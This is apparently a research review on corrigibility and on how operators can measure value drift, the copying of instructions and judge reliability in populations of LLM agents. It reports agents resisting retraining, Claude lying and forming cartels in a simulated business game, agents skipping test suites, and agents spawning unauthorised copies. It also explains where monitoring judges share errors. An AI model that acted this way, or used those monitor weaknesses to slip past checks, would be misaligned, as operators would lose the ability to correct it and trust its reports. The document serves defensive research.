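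Corrigibility carries over from individuals to groups if the payoffs simply add up. One agent's action then adds the same amount to each of the other's options, so it cannot change which is best. This holds for any number of agents, but it can fail if the payoffs depart slightly from a simple sum. Suppose an agent expects to earn 0.40 by launching a campaign alone, and running both agents' campaigns brings an extra 0.15. If the other agent launches, the first agent's contribution is 0.55, which is over the limit, so it no longer waits. Operators could reduce this problem by giving agents tasks that affect each other as little as possible.

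An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example that bears on recovery, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyberattack. Each side gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, because neither system gains by changing alone. A system should wait if it thinks the probability that the other will wait is above one third. A false alarm that lowers this estimate below one third can therefore move both systems to the worse outcome, and they may stay there after the alarm is over. Agrawal and colleagues do not allow the agents to communicate in either example, and a credible promise to wait might help.

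### Stability against correction

A property that protects good values from change can also protect bad ones. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why developers may need to change an agent's goal later. They may have specified it badly, the agent may have generalised it wrongly from its training, or their own preferences may have changed. An agent that has learned only part of the intended goal may already have a reason to resist further training.

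Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses a dilemma that critics of alignment research pose. An AI that resists attempts to make it evil might also resist its developers, but if it doesn't resist, anyone who can retrain it can make it evil.

There is some evidence that the two goals conflict in practice. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson also expects that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their current goals more firmly and become less corrigible.

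A Gödel machine has the same problem in a purer form. It would voluntarily adopt a new utility function only if it could prove that the switch would score higher under the old one. If the old function is wrong, the proof requirement helps preserve the error.

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. The aim is an agent that pursues its task but accepts changes that arrive through designated channels. Messages from other agents would not count as one of these channels, so in principle the agent could resist its peers and still accept correction from its developers.

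Suppose operators in the reference-copy model find that the approved values were wrong and retrain the agents, but leave the old reference in place. With a pull of 0.1, half of their correction disappears in about seven rounds. If they change the reference instead, the same pull moves the population about 65% of the way to the new values in ten rounds. A strong pull therefore speeds up correction by whoever controls the reference copy, but anyone who steals that control could corrupt the population just as quickly. Operators would need to keep earlier versions where neither the agents nor an intruder could overwrite them.

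## What to measure in such a population

Old versions are useful only if operators notice that a population has changed and know which version to restore. They need more than one measurement to do both.

| Measurement | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Behaviour of a sample of agents on fixed tests | How common a behaviour is now | The cause, and variants that only a few agents have |
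| Ancestry | A log of every edit, or tags inside the files | The source of a change and everything derived from it | Influence that leaves no edit |
| Copying | Files and messages, with times and senders | The reproduction number | Copies that agents have reworded beyond recognition |
| Selection | All candidates and the judge's scores | A forecast of the next change | Values that nobody scores |
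| Size | The same tests on larger and larger populations | How behaviour depends on the number of agents | Thresholds above the largest test |

### How many answers a value test needs

Suppose operators want to know how often agents skip the full test suite. Each round they draw a random sample of agents, give them fixed tasks that nobody uses for training or selection, and count how many skip the suite. To distinguish a rate of *p*₁ in one round from *p*₂ in another, they need about

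*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers per round. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 15%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

Slow drift is much harder to detect from one round to the next. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 11% takes about 14,700 answers per round. If the rate rises by one percentage point per round, operators do better to compare each round with the first. After five rounds the gap is five points, and 680 answers per round are enough to detect it.

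The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If 68 agents give ten answers each, and answers from the same agent have a correlation of 0.2, the 680 answers carry as much information as 680/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 243, independent ones. To get the equivalent of 680 independent answers, operators would need about 190 agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster, so answers from different agents can be correlated too.

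A sample that measures the average well can still miss a new variant. If one agent in a population of 1,000 has the variant, a random sample of 68 agents has only a 7% chance of including that agent. Once ten agents have it, the sample has about a 50% chance of including at least one of them.

The model that the agents run on can also change. In Wu and Xiao's (2026) *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, agents decided whether to give part of their money to a partner. The share that gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same. Operators can check for this by giving the same tasks on the same day to the population and to fresh agents that have never interacted with it. If both groups change, the cause is probably the model and not the agents' influence on one another.

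### When answers do not match actions

Questionnaires are the easiest way to collect hundreds of answers, but consistent answers may not predict behaviour well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questions about habits such as refusing too often, and repeated them 30 times. The models answered very consistently, but their self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of samples of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

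These are mostly habits of conversation, so the result may not carry over to values such as honesty. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites some studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings and others that found persistent gaps between the two.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt questionnaire results for agents. It argues that a model answering a short question is in a very different situation from an agent built on the same model. The agent reads long, messy inputs in which nobody points out the moral issue, and it acts over many steps instead of picking from a list. The paper cites experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, though it concedes that the evidence is preliminary.

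A better way to measure the testing habit would therefore be to give an agent real code and the means to run the suite, then record what it does. Operators should do this once in an empty workspace and once with a copy of the population's current shared record, because Vaid's agents cheated mainly when they could see an accepted cheat. The run in the empty workspace measures how the agent behaves without the record's influence, while the run with the record is closer to how it will behave at work. Such tests take more computing time than questions, so operators may have to accept a smaller sample and detect only larger changes.

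### Keeping a record of ancestry

Value tests give the rate of a behaviour but not its origin. Suppose 40 of 100 instruction files contain the short testing rule, and the other 60 contain the full rule with its condition. A week later the counts are 52 and 48. At least two histories fit:

- Agents reworded 12 of the full rules and dropped the condition, while every file left one successor.
- Nobody reworded anything, but agents copied files with the short rule more often.

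In the Price equation, the first change is entirely transmission and the second is entirely selection. An observer can tell them apart with a record of which file came from which, but not with two snapshots of the population alone.

A record also preserves ancestors that looked unimportant at the time. *Innovation in viruses* describes Aevol, a simulation that logs every replication. The final population need not descend from the best individual in each generation, so a researcher who saved only the best would sometimes follow a line that died out. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced the descent of Avida programs that had evolved complex functions. Some mutations that were harmful when they appeared had served as stepping stones to those functions. An operator who reviewed only the edits that improved an agent's results could miss the one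 that made a later problem possible.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what software should store with each new memory: the source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, its confidence and the update history. The software should record the author and time itself rather than rely on the agent to supply them. In the mind-virus experiments, some successful variants had acquired a list of previous carriers, so a history that agents write into the text may help make the text persuasive.

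Tools for undoing changes already exist. Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier revision of a single memory, and *ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's whole memory to an earlier state that a user describes in ordinary language. Either could remove the short rule from one agent, but operators would have to trace the copies in other agents' files to remove those too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 153 of 435 works dealt with where memories come from. Most of those log sources for accountability but don't maintain the links needed for deletion and rollback. This gap is widest when agents condense several memories into one, which is also when a rule is likely to lose its exceptions.

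A central log can become a bottleneck in very large populations. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) tests an alternative in which each program carries its own history as a tag that doesn't affect its behaviour. The tag gains a random number in every generation. If two programs have the tags 7-2-9-4 and 7-2-5-1, their lineages separated after the second number.

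Shorter numbers save space but match by chance more often. With a single bit per generation, unrelated entries match half the time, so two lines appear on average to have separated one generation later than they did. With a byte, the chance of a false match is 1 in 256. The software can also save space by discarding old entries, but this makes the date of the split less exact.

Moreno and colleagues tested these tags on programs with one parent each. An instruction file may combine text from several others, so each passage would need its own tag, and a rewrite could remove the tag. Tags would work best where software does the copying.

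### Finding copies and estimating their spread

Software can find exact copies by searching for long passages that recur in different files. Compression, which the BFF researchers used to detect takeovers, can reveal copying across a whole collection of files. Neither method detects a message that agents have reworded, so operators need people or a language model to compare meanings.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried judging whole transcripts and questioning agents afterwards, but found the results noisy. They instead compared the agents' memory files, because that is where agents write what they intend to keep.

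Agents can produce similar text without copying each other, as some did when they independently chose the same branch name. Operators therefore need a comparison group of agents with the same model and task but no contact with each other. Only repetition beyond what occurs in that group is evidence of copying.

If operators record times and senders, they can reconstruct who passed a text to whom and average the number of agents that each carrier infected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) did this for a simulated outbreak. Agents infected near the end of a run have little time to infect others, so including them makes the average too low. Even among agents infected at least 20 or so steps before the end in that outbreak, 43% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections.

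Small samples are unreliable when some carriers infect many more agents than others do. Suppose ten carriers infect 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 others. The reproduction number is 1.0, but without the last carrier it would be 0.56.

It also makes harmless-looking tests less reassuring. If the number of agents each carrier infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean *R* and dispersion *k* (a small *k* means more unevenness), the probability *q* that one introduction dies out satisfies

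*q* = (1 + *R*(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*).

For *R* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, the probability *q* that a single introduction dies out is about 77%. With the same *R* but three meetings per agent and a 50% chance of transmission at each, *q* is only 24%. In the first population, where transmission is more uneven, three test introductions in a row would all die out 45% of the time, even though the text can spread.

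An average can also hide a susceptible group. A reproduction number of 0.8 could be the average of 1.4 among agents on one model and 0.2 among agents on another. If the two groups rarely meet, the text keeps spreading in the first. Operators should also record why agents stop carrying a text. *Collective Loss of Control* counts an agent as recovered whether it corrected itself or somebody reset it, but only self-correction would protect a population that nobody is watching.

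### Seeing selection before values move

Multiplying spread by agreement gives a forecast of the next change in a value. Looking at the two separately can also show why a value is holding steady. For example, if agreement is 0.8 but spread is zero, the value may move quickly once new variants arrive.

To calculate both, operators have to save every candidate, including rejected ones, along with the judge's scores. Many systems keep only the winners, which aren't enough to work out what the judge was selecting for. The same approach could work for instruction files. Operators would score each file for a value and check whether the score correlates with how often other agents copy from the file.

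Spread and agreement cover only the values that somebody scores, and they miss traits that the selected data carry but no answer visibly expresses, as in subliminal learning. A more direct check is to train two copies of the model, one on the judge's choices and one on an equally large random selection from the same candidates. If the copies then behave differently on the value tests, the judge's choices probably caused the difference, whether or not the trait is visible in the text. This check requires an extra training run and still depends on testing for the right trait. Operators would have to repeat it with different random seeds, because two training runs can differ by chance.

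### How independent the judges are

Most of these measurements need a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether an answer expresses a value or two texts mean the same thing. Several judges help less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges by giving each of five open models two kinds of prompt. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

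Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the added independence did not always make the verdicts more accurate. The majority vote of the three strong judges was more accurate than the mixed panel's on one set of examples (93.3% against 91.5%) and less accurate on a set about safety (68.0% against 71.3%).

Anderson's advice to draw monitors from different model families is sensible, but the benefit may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as those from a single provider.

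Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not achieve much. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

| Each judge's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
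| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations, within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The error rates are invented. Halving them helps far more than changing families. In the researchers' experiment, pairing across families lowered joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

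Operators can catch some errors that two judges share without knowing the right answers. They separately ask each judge whether it accepts the claim that an edit makes an agent more likely to skip tests, and whether it accepts the claim that the edit does not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish them from two judges who are right. Gorbett and colleagues found that judges trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the check catches few of their errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and shared mistakes directly.

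A judge from inside the population may change its standards along with the behaviour it measures. For example, if agents skip tests twice as often but the judge now excuses half the cases, the measured rate stays the same. Operators can detect this by having the judge rescore a set of answers from the first round. Because the answers are the same, a consistent shift in the scores means the judge has changed. Operators have to keep the archive, the questions and the trusted examples where agents cannot edit them.

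### Testing larger populations step by step

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Tests on single agents can still be informative if they include the right context. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents whether they would share a social media post after a given number of their contacts had shared it. Agents shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

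Both cases have the same proportion, so a test that varied only the proportion would have mispredicted how posts spread. Single-agent tests that also included the number of contacts predicted the outcome in networks of 1,000 agents, including the point at which a post began to spread widely. These agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Agents that keep files and edit one another's instructions would be much harder to test as completely.

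A weak bias can also be hard to detect in a small population. In the Moran process, suppose half the files start with a variant that is 1% more likely to serve as a source. The variant has a 51% chance of taking over a population of 8, close to the 50% expected without the bias, but a 98% chance of taking over a population of 800. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) reports this pattern in a naming game with GPT-4o, in which the winning word varied between runs with 8 agents but was always the same with 800.

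There is also no single group size at which testing becomes safe. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated naming games using response probabilities taken from four models. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

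A safeguard that works in a small group may stop working in a large one. Wu and Xiao simulated a population in which agents that had been cheated warned four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that a relevant warning could influence fell from 75% to 1.3%. With a public record, the share stayed near 93%. In a version with language models, warnings led to ten sanctions among 8 agents, but among 64 agents no warning reached any of the 945 decisions.

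*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that some strategies for managing a shared resource worked in small groups but failed badly in large ones. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 55% and 65% of agents went along with a view they privately opposed, with no clear trend as group size increased from 10 to 40 agents.

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" for the danger that agents might start more agents without permission:

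1. Run a small population in a closed environment and measure how often it succeeds at the tasks that such growth would require.
2. Repeat this with larger populations to find how success depends on size.
3. Estimate how many agents the acquired computers could support, and how quickly defenders would shut them down.
4. Calculate the size at which growth would begin, and keep deployments below it.

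Developers would repeat the process for every new generation of models, because more capable agents lower the threshold.

The sample-size formula shows how many attempts this could take. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the chance of success only from 10% to 12.2%. Detecting that increase takes about 3,300 attempts at each size, and every attempt occupies the whole group. Going straight from 16 to 256 agents raises the chance to 18%, which takes about 270 attempts at each size to detect, but developers would then be running 16 times as many agents as they had tested. Going to 512 would pass the example's threshold of 463. The forecast also depends on the mix of models, tools and budgets staying the same, so developers who change the mix would have to start again with a small population.
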